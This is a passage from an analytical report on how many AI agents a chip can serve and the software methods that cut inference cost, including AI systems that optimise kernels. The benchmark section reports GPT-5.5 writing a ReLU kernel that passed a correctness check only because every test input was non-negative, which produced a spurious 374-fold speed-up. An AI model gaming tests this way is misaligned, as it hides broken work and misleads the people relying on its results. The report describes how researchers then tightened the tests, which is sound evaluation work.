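| H200 (Hopper, the previous generation) | 1.4 | 2,600 | Artificial Analysis |

The newer system serves about 24 times as many agents per megawatt and 41 times as many per chip. Nvidia's headline claim is "up to 20x". The speed behind these figures is also unclear, because Nvidia gives the slowest tier as 30 tokens per second and Artificial Analysis gives it as 20. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), a secondary source, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second. The two figures may both be right, since agents per megawatt multiplied by tokens per second comes to about 1.8 million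 in each case. Callahan also reports 3,551 agents per megawatt for AMD's MI355X.

These ratios depend on how each system was configured as well as on chip design. Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the ones for the H200 and the MI355X and warns that those two may have more room for improvement. The H200 result looks low. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. At 30 tokens per second, 1.4 agents need about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second for decode, which is 0.2% of the H200's 8-bit peak. Even if processing prompts makes the total several times higher, most of the chip's computing capacity is unused.

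Software tuning can change such results greatly. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that software changes raised one chip's output on this model from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second within 26 days of the model's release, although the lower figure came from the first software version that ran at all.

The number of linked chips also matters. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take half a byte each, they fill about 800 GB. In a server with eight H200s, each chip holds and fetches about 100 GB of them. In a rack of 72 chips, each chip's share is only 11 GB, which leaves far more memory and bandwidth for caches. So part of the gain comes from linking more chips with fast connections, which also reduces the delays in Erdil's model. On AgentX, Nvidia reports a smaller advantage over the H200 for the same model, up to 15-fold in throughput per megawatt.

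At the rates in the table, a gigawatt would power about 61 million agents on GB300 racks, or 2.6 million on H200s. Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw. A real one-gigawatt data centre would serve fewer agents, because it also has to power other processors, networking and cooling.

Agents with longer histories would lower the count further. The median AgentX request has about five times as many input tokens as the average AA-AgentPerf request. If each cache on the example chip were five times as large, the chip could serve 10 sessions instead of 50 at a speed of 40 tokens per second. Also, 44% of AgentX sessions include subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel and need their own caches. A single agent can therefore occupy several sessions.

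Artificial Analysis has since dropped the fixed tiers. By November 2026, the main chart on its leaderboard, *AA-AgentPerf*, plotted total throughput per megawatt against the speed of each request. The chart also used a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Total throughput includes prompt tokens read from cache, so we can't convert it into a number of agents unless we know how long their histories are.

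## Software methods that make an AI cheaper to run

Operators can run more AIs on the same chips by using less chip time to produce each token, by switching to a model with fewer active parameters, or by having the model write less for each task. The most detailed public evidence comes from developers of open models, especially the Chinese company DeepSeek, so many of the figures below are developers' measurements of their own models.

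### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, which raises u and, on chips with circuits for the shorter format, C as well.

Four bits allow at most 16 values. In the common format FP4, the available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. Real weights don't fit these sizes, so software divides them into small blocks and gives each block its own scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scale factor of 0.005 lets the block cover that range, in steps of 0.0025 near zero. The scale factors take up space too. In one of DeepSeek's 4-bit formats, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per number.

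Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make its answers worse. DeepSeek limits the damage by rounding during the last phase of training (*DeepSeek-V4* technical report, 2026). The software keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounds them to 4 bits, and runs the model with the rounded weights. It then applies each training correction to the precise copy, so training finds weights that still work after rounding.

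DeepSeek V4 Pro stores its experts, which hold most of its 1.6 trillion parameters, in 4 bits. On current chips this saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because the chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones a third more efficiently.

A later model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also keeps most of its KV cache in 4 bits. DeepSeek's report on it, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the loss in performance as marginal. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens in 8 bits because that part is more sensitive to rounding.

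There isn't much room left to reduce the number of bits used to store each number. Moving from 16 bits to 4.5 shrinks the data 3.6-fold. Moving on to 2 bits with the same scale factors, or 2.5 bits in total, would shrink it only another 1.8-fold, and each number could then take only four values.

### Compressed and sparse attention

A standard model stores an entry for every earlier token in every layer and reads all of these entries each time it generates a new token. DeepSeek V4 merges entries to save memory (compressed attention) and reads only some of them for each new token (sparse attention).

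About half of V4 Pro's layers merge every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens of history become 250,000 entries. A small scoring component scans short 4-bit versions of all these entries, and the layer then reads only the 1,024 most relevant to the new token. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, about 7,800 for the same history. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

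DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. That length is the most favourable case for V4 Pro. In a short session, processing the history takes little compute, and most of the FLOP go to applying the model's weights. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, so it needs about a third more FLOP per token in short sessions.

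A model can shrink its cache by storing fewer bytes per entry, covering more tokens with each entry, and sharing each entry among more layers. These savings multiply because they act on different things. V4.1 Flash combines all three and needs 890 bytes per token of history, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. The median AgentX request, with 142,016 input tokens, therefore takes about 126 MB, compared with 55 GB under the first model's design. V4.1 Flash also needs only a quarter more FLOP for each new token when the history grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

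V4.1 Flash also halves the compute needed for prefill, the stage that processes the prompt. The upper 20 of its 40 layers build their long-range cache from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half of the model. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates.

These designs could make a model miss a detail, either because the scoring component skips it or because merging blurs it. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash performs better than V4 Flash overall, but V4.1 Flash is also larger and had more training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the compression reduces performance. Operators also can't simply switch on compressed attention, because the developer has to train the model to use it.

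### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. Checking several guesses together adds little time when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory, because it loads the weights only once for all the guesses.

The check leaves the large model's behaviour unchanged. If the draft model assigned probability q to a token and the large model assigns it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p ÷ q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and takes a corrected token from the large model. If it accepts every guess, the large model adds one more token. Each pass therefore yields at least one token, even when the first guess is rejected.

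*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the expected number of tokens per pass:

E = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

γ is the number of drafted tokens and α is the chance of accepting each one. When α is 80%, drafting four tokens yields 3.4 tokens per pass on average, and drafting eight yields 4.3.

Drafting takes time too. The speed-up, according to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), is roughly

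S = E ÷ (1 + γ × c)

where c is the cost of drafting one token relative to one pass of the large model. If c is 0.1, four drafted tokens make generation 2.4 times as fast, and so do eight. The last four guesses cost as much as they bring in. Drafting pays only while the extra accepted tokens outweigh the cost of proposing them, as *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) notes.

The formula for E assumes that every guess has the same, independent chance of success, but in practice the chance depends on the guess's position and on how the draft model works. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a drafter that writes its guesses one at a time with one that produces them all at once. On chat, the sequential drafter's acceptance rate rose from 53% for the first token to 74% for later tokens, given that the earlier guesses had passed. The parallel drafter's rate started at 72% and fell to 63%,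 because it can't match its guesses to each other. For example, if "of course" and "no problem" are both likely replies, it may propose "of problem".

DSpark guesses several tokens in parallel, then adjusts each one to fit the token before it. With seven drafted tokens and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it produced an average of 5.6 tokens per pass on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on chat.

On a busy chip, checking drafted tokens that turn out to be wrong takes up capacity that other sessions could use. When the large model checked every drafted token in chat, it rejected more than half. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and sends it for checking only if that would raise the chip's total output at the current load.

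In DeepSeek's live service, DSpark made V4 Flash 60% to 85% faster for each user than the previous system, which drafted one token at a time. This comparison holds total throughput constant, so each session ran faster but fewer ran at once. Similarly, in Erdil's model, at an 80% acceptance rate and a fixed cost per token, drafting adds 66% to each session's throughput for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B. To run more AIs instead of faster ones, an operator has to hold the speed of each session constant, and the gain then depends on how much unused arithmetic capacity the chip has.

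### Reusing cached prefixes

When an agent resends its history, a server that has kept the KV cache for the part it already processed (the prefix) only needs to process what is new. The formula for N omits this saving because it counts only the tokens an AI writes, but less prefill leaves more of C for decode.

Small changes in the share of input that comes from the cache have a large effect on the work of prefill. In the median AgentX request, lowering that share from 95% to 90% doubles the number of tokens left to process, from about 7,100 to 14,200.

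*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) collects results from the engineers who maintain the main serving programs. On AMD chips, reloading a 32,000-token prefix from the server's ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. For DeepSeek V4 on vLLM, a widely used open program, reloading prefixes that no longer fit in the chip's memory raised output by 82% over recomputing them.

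Much of the recent improvement came from fixing software that failed to reuse caches it already had. AMD's serving program, ATOM, found matching prefixes in most cases but discarded over 90% of these matches because it had deleted the small piece of cache for the most recent tokens. Keeping this piece at selected points raised the cache hit rate from 5.6% to 96%.

To reuse its cache, each session also has to return to the chip that holds it. In a test of the open model MiniMax M3, sessions went to the wrong chips so often that the cache hit rate was 29% when 96% was possible. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, reuse collapses if a router sends the turns of one conversation to different machines.

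Reusing an exact prefix shouldn't change a model's answers, but it can if the software has bugs. In one test with a shared prefix of 127,500 tokens, a model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts because the program had put parts of the cache in the wrong places. A speed test alone would not have revealed this error. After a fix, the model found all 128.

Storing caches also takes space. If an operator saves V4's uncompressed entries for recent tokens across the whole history, they take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. The operator can leave them out and recompute them when the session resumes, but reconstructing them exactly for V4 Pro requires reprocessing about 7,800 tokens (128 for each of 61 layers). V4.1 Flash replays only the last window of tokens, which reconstructs them approximately. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the loss in quality is negligible, and the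 stored cache is about an eighth the size of V4 Flash's.

Prefix reuse can't help with new text, such as a file the agent has just opened or the instructions for a new subagent. It also doesn't reduce the work of decoding, because the chip still has to read the cache to generate each token.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Many operators use one group of chips for prefill and another for decode, so that new prompts don't interrupt sessions that are writing. The prefill chips build the KV cache and send it over the network to the decode chips. The operator can then choose a different batch size for each group, and u rises because the decode chips keep large batches running without interruption.

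The evidence for this method is mixed. Nvidia's best AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro use separate groups on its GB200 and GB300 racks. But when AMD split the same model between two groups of eight MI355X chips, throughput rose only slightly at high load and fell in the configurations tuned for speed. Users also waited much longer for the first token. Quilici and colleagues judge that AMD's version is not yet practical for realistic workloads.

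Sending the cache can also be a bottleneck. With MiniMax M3, the two groups divided the cache differently, so the software had to send each cache in thousands of small pieces. The slowest 1% of transfers took 27 seconds or more. When the software combined the pieces before sending them, that figure fell to an eighth of a second.

Better scheduling on shared machines can bring some of the same benefit. The serving program SGLang had been giving new prompts priority over sessions that were already generating output. Forcing it to do some decoding between prompts raised output on V4 Pro by 141%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Splitting also helps less where prefix reuse works well, because less prefill remains to interrupt decoding.

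### The same ability from fewer active parameters

The methods described so far make a given model cheaper to run. Developers can also lower f by building a model that does the same work with fewer active parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer of V4 Pro, for example, has 384 experts to choose from and uses six of them per token, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore needs about 98 billion FLOP per token for its weights, compared with 3.2 trillion if it used all 1.6 trillion parameters. The true saving is less than 33-fold, because a model that used all its parameters for every token could match V4 Pro's ability with far fewer than 1.6 trillion.

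The chips still have to hold all the experts in memory and keep the experts busy. Each of V4 Pro's experts processes only one token in 64, so the batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit on H100s grows from about 300 tokens, by Erdil's formula, to about 19,000. Storing the experts in 4 bits would halve that batch. The chips also have to pass tokens between experts. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that does this while the arithmetic is running, and reports that it makes inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as good versions without the overlap.

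Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. The student can learn from the text the teacher writes, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on text from its reasoning model R1. A student with 14 billion parameters solved about 70% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 73%, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47%. Distillation can therefore make an existing ability much cheaper to use, but someone has to build the large model first.

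DeepSeek also uses distillation to combine models. For V4, it trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student model to imitate whichever specialist suited each task. Operators can then serve every task from one set of weights and batch all their sessions together.

Better architecture, data and training methods also reduce how large a model needs to be. Before their final training, V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, scored higher than V3.2, with 37 billion, on 17 of the 24 tests in *DeepSeek-V4*. It scored lower on some mathematics and coding tests, including BigCodeBench, where it scored 57% and V3.2 scored 64%.

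DeepSeek says its next model, V4.1 Flash, matched V4 Pro's knowledge, reasoning and coding at the same stage of training with a quarter of the active parameters, although figures it gives elsewhere work out to a third in decode and a sixth in prefill. V4.1 Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which can stay in the server's ordinary memory.

The smaller model, V4.1 Flash, also took less compute to train than V4 Pro, at least before the final stage. It learned from 45 trillion tokens and V4 Pro from 33 trillion, but the usual estimate of training compute, six times the tokens times the active parameters, gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4.1 Flash and 10 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro. Developers can make up for a model's smaller size by using more compute to train it, but that doesn't seem to explain this case.

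Small models tend to lose factual knowledge first. On a test of short factual questions, the smaller V4 Flash answered 30% correctly and V4 Pro answered 55%. An agent that can look facts up may not need to remember them, but each search uses extra tokens.

### How fast the required size is falling

Xiao and colleagues estimate how quickly ability per parameter rises, a trend they call the "densing law". They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores, divided by the number the model has. Among open models, the highest density has doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model of a given ability would need about one-eleventh as many parameters after a year.

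This estimate is the most relevant to inference, because f is proportional to active parameters. However, it depends on benchmarks, and developers may have trained on similar questions. Some of the gain also comes from training small models for longer, which takes extra compute. The law also doesn't account for the number of tokens, so it understates the compute a small model uses if it has to reason for longer to get the same score.

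Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how fast the compute needed to train, rather than run, a model of a given ability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6-fold, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold. An analysis by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives 16-fold to 60-fold. That analysis measures how fast developers catch up with abilities that leading models already have, which is easier than reaching them first, partly because they can use the leading models to help train their own.

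All three estimates concern training, so they don't directly measure how many more AIs a chip can run, but they can be roughly converted. Developers who want the best model from a given amount of training compute increase parameters and training tokens by about the same factor, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. If the required compute falls 9-fold, the required number of parameters falls 3-fold.

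| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same ability | Yearly fall in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.4-fold (1 to 7) |
| MIRI researcher | 16-fold to 60-fold | 4-fold to 8-fold |
| Densing law | not measured | 11-fold, measured directly |

The densing law's figure is well above the converted ones. The conversion assumes that developers don't also use extra training compute to make models smaller, and if they have been doing so, we would expect this gap.

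### Fewer tokens for the same task

Writing fewer tokens per task raises the number of human-equivalents without changing N.

Developers can train a model to reason for more or less time as required. DeepSeek V4 has three settings: no visible reasoning, reasoning, and reasoning for as long as it can. DeepSeek trained a separate version for each setting, with different penalties for long answers, and then merged them. Shorter reasoning is less accurate on hard problems, so this method saves compute when the longest setting is kept for tasks that need it.

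A smaller model can write more tokens than a larger one and still use less compute. V4 Flash gets results comparable to V4 Pro's on reasoning tasks if it has a larger thinking budget, though it still falls behind on the most complex agent tasks. It has 13 billion active parameters to V4 Pro's 49 billion, so it does less arithmetic as long as it writes less than about 3.8 times as many tokens.

Agents also waste tokens by repeating earlier reasoning. V3.2 discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, then had to reconstruct it. V4 keeps all of its reasoning in sessions with tools. This makes the history longer, but compression means that long histories now take little compute to process.

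Sending easy steps in a long session to a small model can use more compute than keeping them on the large model, because the small model can't use the large model's KV cache. In the AgentX tests of DeepSeek V4, the median request had about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. If V4 Pro has 95% of the input in its cache, it processes about 4,800 tokens, which takes 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the weights. V4 Flash would have to process the whole history, which takes 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about five times as much. DeepSeek avoids this problem in its chatbot by having the large model handle small side tasks, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, because that model already has the conversation in its cache. Small models save more when they get a short, separate task, or when they stay with a session long enough to build up their own cache.

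### Which gains multiply

The example chip from the previous section has 250 GB of memory, which holds 100 GB of weights and a 2 GB cache for each session. At 40 tokens per second for each AI, the chip can fetch 200 GB per step, enough for the weights and the caches of 50 sessions, while its arithmetic units could serve 500.

The table shows the effect of storing the weights in 4 bits, shrinking each cache to an eighth of its size, or having the model check three drafted tokens per step with an 80% acceptance rate. The lowest of the three limits determines the result. The calculation leaves out prefill, the draft model, the arithmetic of attention, and any speedup in arithmetic from 4-bit weights.

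| Change | Sessions that fit in memory | Limit from bandwidth | Limit from arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 4-bit weights | 100 | 75 | 500 | 75 |
| Cache shrunk to an eighth | 600 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Drafting | 75 | 245 | 369 | 75 |
| 4-bit weights and smaller cache | 800 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| All three | 800 | 2,161 | 369 | 369 |

Used separately, the 4-bit weights give 1.5 times as many sessions and the smaller cache gives eight times as many. If these gains multiplied, the two together would give 12 times as many, or 600, but the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at 500. A real chip would reach its limit sooner. At 65% of peak speed, roughly what Epoch AI found for the stages limited by arithmetic, the limit would be 325 sessions, which the smaller cache alone would be enough to reach.

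Drafting helps the unmodified chip, but after the other two changes it reduces the number of sessions by 131. The model checks four tokens per step and keeps fewer than three on average, so it wastes about a quarter of its arithmetic. This waste does no harm while the arithmetic units have spare capacity, but after those two changes they limit how many sessions the chip can run. A scheduler like DSpark's would then stop checking most guesses.

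Once arithmetic is the limit, the operator needs a method that reduces arithmetic. Suppose a new model does the same work with half the parameters. With 4-bit weights and the smaller cache, the arithmetic limit rises from 500 sessions to 1,000, but bandwidth limits the chip to 700, so halving f gives 1.4 times as many AIs. Halving the number of tokens per task doubles the tasks finished per day in every row of the table, and the shorter histories also shrink the caches.

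Some methods make others work better. Cache compression, for example, makes split serving and prefix reuse cheaper, as well as decode. At 50 GB per second, a prefill machine could send V4.1 Flash's 126 MB cache to a decode machine in 2.5 milliseconds, while a 55 GB cache would take more than a second.

The densing law and published estimates of algorithmic progress both include better data, better architectures and distillation, so multiplying them would count those improvements twice. Gains from prefix reuse or split serving are separate, because these methods change neither the number of parameters nor the compute needed for training.

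## AI systems that make AI software more efficient

AI systems already write some of the code that determines how many AIs a chip can run. In most of these systems, a language model proposes a change to a program, and a second program checks that the new version still gives correct results and measures its speed. The best versions then become the starting point for the next round.

### How the loop works

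The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a script that tests and scores each new version. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025), two of Google's Gemini models then write altered versions of the program, with a fast model used to try many ideas and a stronger model used to find better ideas.

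AlphaEvolve stores the scored versions in a database and includes some of them when it prompts the models for new ones. It also keeps weaker versions that work differently, because always picking the top scorer would soon leave it refining a single idea. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes an experiment in which the team removed the database and gave the models only the original program each time. The system then got worse results from the same compute on two mathematical problems.

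Newer systems let the model handle more of the optimization process. In Nvidia's *AVO* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 edits attention kernels for the B200 chip, reads the documentation, and keeps a record of its earlier edits, compiler messages and timings.

Kernels suit this loop because a computer can score them quickly. It can run a kernel in milliseconds or less and check the output against the existing version's. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes individual changes that the loop made to encryption code, not AI code, running on Google's AI chips (TPUs). Within 24 hours on 100 chips, AlphaEvolve cut the time for one operation from 10 milliseconds to 4, starting from code by human specialists. It restructured a loop in the code so that the chip loaded shared values once instead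 of repeatedly, split a large array so that loading could overlap with calculation, and removed a needless conversion between number formats. Two other operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

That search took at most 2,400 chip-hours, not counting the chips that ran the language model. A 1% efficiency gain across a fleet of 10,000 chips would save that many chip-hours in a day.

The loop works much less well for model design, because the only sure way to score a design is to train a model with it. Training DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 12 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. A model's quality also can't be measured by one number. V4 Flash beat V3.2 on most tests but not all, and an evaluator would have to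 decide whether such a model counts as an improvement.

### What AlphaEvolve has done for Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler, Borg, to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for choosing between machines:

score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so machines that would run out of both at about the same time tend to score higher. A machine on which the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory scores −4.75, so Borg chooses the first.

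The team developed the rule on a simulator of Google's data centres and tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. Measured after deployment, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had already been running for over a year. The rule balances ordinary processors against memory and doesn't account for AI chips, so it probably adds few AI workers. If Google DeepMind could recover 0.7% of its AI chips in the same way, the earlier estimate of 12 million potential workers would grow by about 84,000.

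AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

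The third result, a 32% speed-up of a FlashAttention kernel ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement), benefits inference more directly. FlashAttention is the standard way to compute attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers don't normally touch. It also sped up the steps before and after the kernel by 15%. These speed-ups apply to one configuration of one model that Google runs on GPUs, and the white paper gives no figure for the total cost of running that model.

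The team framed these problems in ways that limited what could go wrong. Borg uses the scheduling rule only to rank machines it has already found suitable, and the choice of block size doesn't change what the kernel calculates. AlphaEvolve could have introduced an error in FlashAttention, so the system compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every input.

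A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had made the system a regular part of its infrastructure work, including TPU design. AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It had also cut by 20% the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and suggested compiler changes that reduced software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. These savings are mostly in storage and general computing. The update gives no new figure for the cost of training or running Gemini.

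### Amdahl's law

A kernel that runs 23% faster saved only 1% of Gemini's training time because the chips spend most of their time on other things. Amdahl's law gives the relationship:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ k)

where a is the share of the original time that the improved part took and k is how many times faster that part has become. The improved part now takes a ÷ k, and everything else takes as long as before.

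For the Gemini kernel, k is 1.23, so the new version saves 1 − 1 ÷ 1.23, or 19%, of the kernel's original running time. If that saving is 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5%. After the improvement, the kernel's share is closer to 4%, so making it another 23% faster would save about 0.8%.

The table shows the overall speed-up for kernels with different shares of the total time.

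| Kernel's share of the time | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.67 | 5.00 |

By the same formula, the FlashAttention speed-up would raise a chip's total output by about 6% if attention took a quarter of the chip's time. Attention takes a larger share in long sessions, so the gain would be larger unless the old kernel was already reading the KV cache as fast as the memory allows.

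To make a large difference, an AI has to improve most of the kernels in a system, or one of the few that take up most of its running time. Small gains can still add up, since twenty changes that each save 1% of the remaining time save 18% together.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code, which must still pass the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

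Amdahl's law implies that the starting code was very inefficient. A 52-fold speed-up cuts the program's running time to less than 2% of the original, so at least 98% of that time must have gone on work that Claude could remove or speed up enormously. A developer's production training code has far less waste. If it already runs at 40% of the chips' peak speed, a rewrite can make it at most 2.5 times as fast unless the new version does less arithmetic.

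Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because every model received the same task, and it shows that Claude got much better at this kind of work within a year. The comparison with people is weaker because Anthropic gives no figure for the speed-up an expert would reach in a week.

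### Kernel benchmarks and their baselines

A speed-up can only be interpreted relative to a baseline, which in research on AI-written kernels is usually PyTorch, the open-source library in which most researchers write their models. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can rewrite 250 PyTorch workloads as faster kernels. It scores a model by the share of its kernels that are both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, where p can be set to any threshold. Models did better when they could see the results of running and profiling their code.

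Some early speed-ups in this field disappeared when researchers tightened the checks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same problems to seven leading models and found two faults in the standard method of scoring the models.

One was a slow baseline. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices much faster by rounding the inputs to a shorter format, TF32, with negligible loss of accuracy for most AI work. One line of code switches this on in PyTorch, but the standard benchmark leaves it off. A kernel that switched it on therefore appeared to be a large improvement, when it only matched the speed practitioners already get.

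The other fault was that every random test input lay between 0 and 1. One of the test problems is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the test data. The kernel passed with a 374-fold speed-up because none of the inputs were negative. Zhang and colleagues added tests with the inputs tripled, divided by 100, and reversed in sign.

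Stricter tests and the corrected baseline together cut the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, which was the best result of the seven. Correcting the baseline had the largest effect on chains of several operations, where it alone cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88. For single operations, the stricter tests cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the corrected baseline cut it further to 0.90.

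| GPT-5.5, corrected scoring | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Problems where it beat PyTorch | Problems where it used less memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.90 | 52% | 82% |
| Chains of operations | 0.85 | 65% | 64% |
| Whole models | 0.92 | 32% | 36% |

GPT-5.5's kernels can still be useful with an average below 1, because an engineer would use them only where they are faster than PyTorch's, which is on about half the problems. The test also gave each model one prompt and five tries, with no chance to run its code and improve it. Systems like AlphaEvolve depend on feedback from running their code, so the result probably understates what they can do.

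Speed tests also usually miss increases in memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use. On a chip serving many sessions, that leaves less room for KV caches, so a faster kernel could reduce the number of AIs the chip can run.

Meta has reported much larger gains in production. Its KernelEvolve system writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to 17-fold over PyTorch. This maximum is measured against general-purpose code that nobody had tuned for the task, so it doesn't suggest that language models could run 17 times as fast. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and experts have already spent years tuning libraries for it.

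The range of operations and chips that KernelEvolve covers may matter more than its largest speedups. Meta runs its models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips, and a kernel for one usually has to be rewritten for the others, which takes an expert two to eight weeks. The models also use more than 200 operations to prepare their data. If a chip lacks a kernel for one of these operations, Meta has to either run that step on a separate group of servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to each request, or keep the model off the chip. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for 160 standard operations on three types of hardware, and it cuts the work on a kernel from weeks to hours. It can also write kernels for MTIA, even though language models' training data doesn't include the chip's design, because Meta gives it a knowledge base about the chip. In the formula for N, this kind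 of work can raise C as well as u, because it lets models run on chips they couldn't use before.

### Models that tune their own servers

OpenAI has published the largest claims about language models improving the systems that run them. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company used to split the requests on a chip into a fixed number of pieces to spread them over the chip's cores, but no single number suited every mix of long and short requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed weeks of real traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which increased token generation speed by more than 20%.

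Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credited the next model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, with rewriting the kernels that OpenAI uses in production. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%. GPT‑5.6 Sol also searched for the best settings for each type of workload, such as the batch size and how to divide a model between chips. OpenAI's engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb because there are so many combinations.

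If the 20% fall in cost came entirely from using less chip time, the same chips could do 25% more work. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run 13 million AI workers, so this would add about 3 million.

A 20% saving is far more than the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel, but it is believable because OpenAI describes work on its production kernels in general, which account for most of what a chip does. By Amdahl's law, if these kernels made up 90% of the cost of serving, they would only need to become about 1.3 times as fast to cut that cost by 20%.

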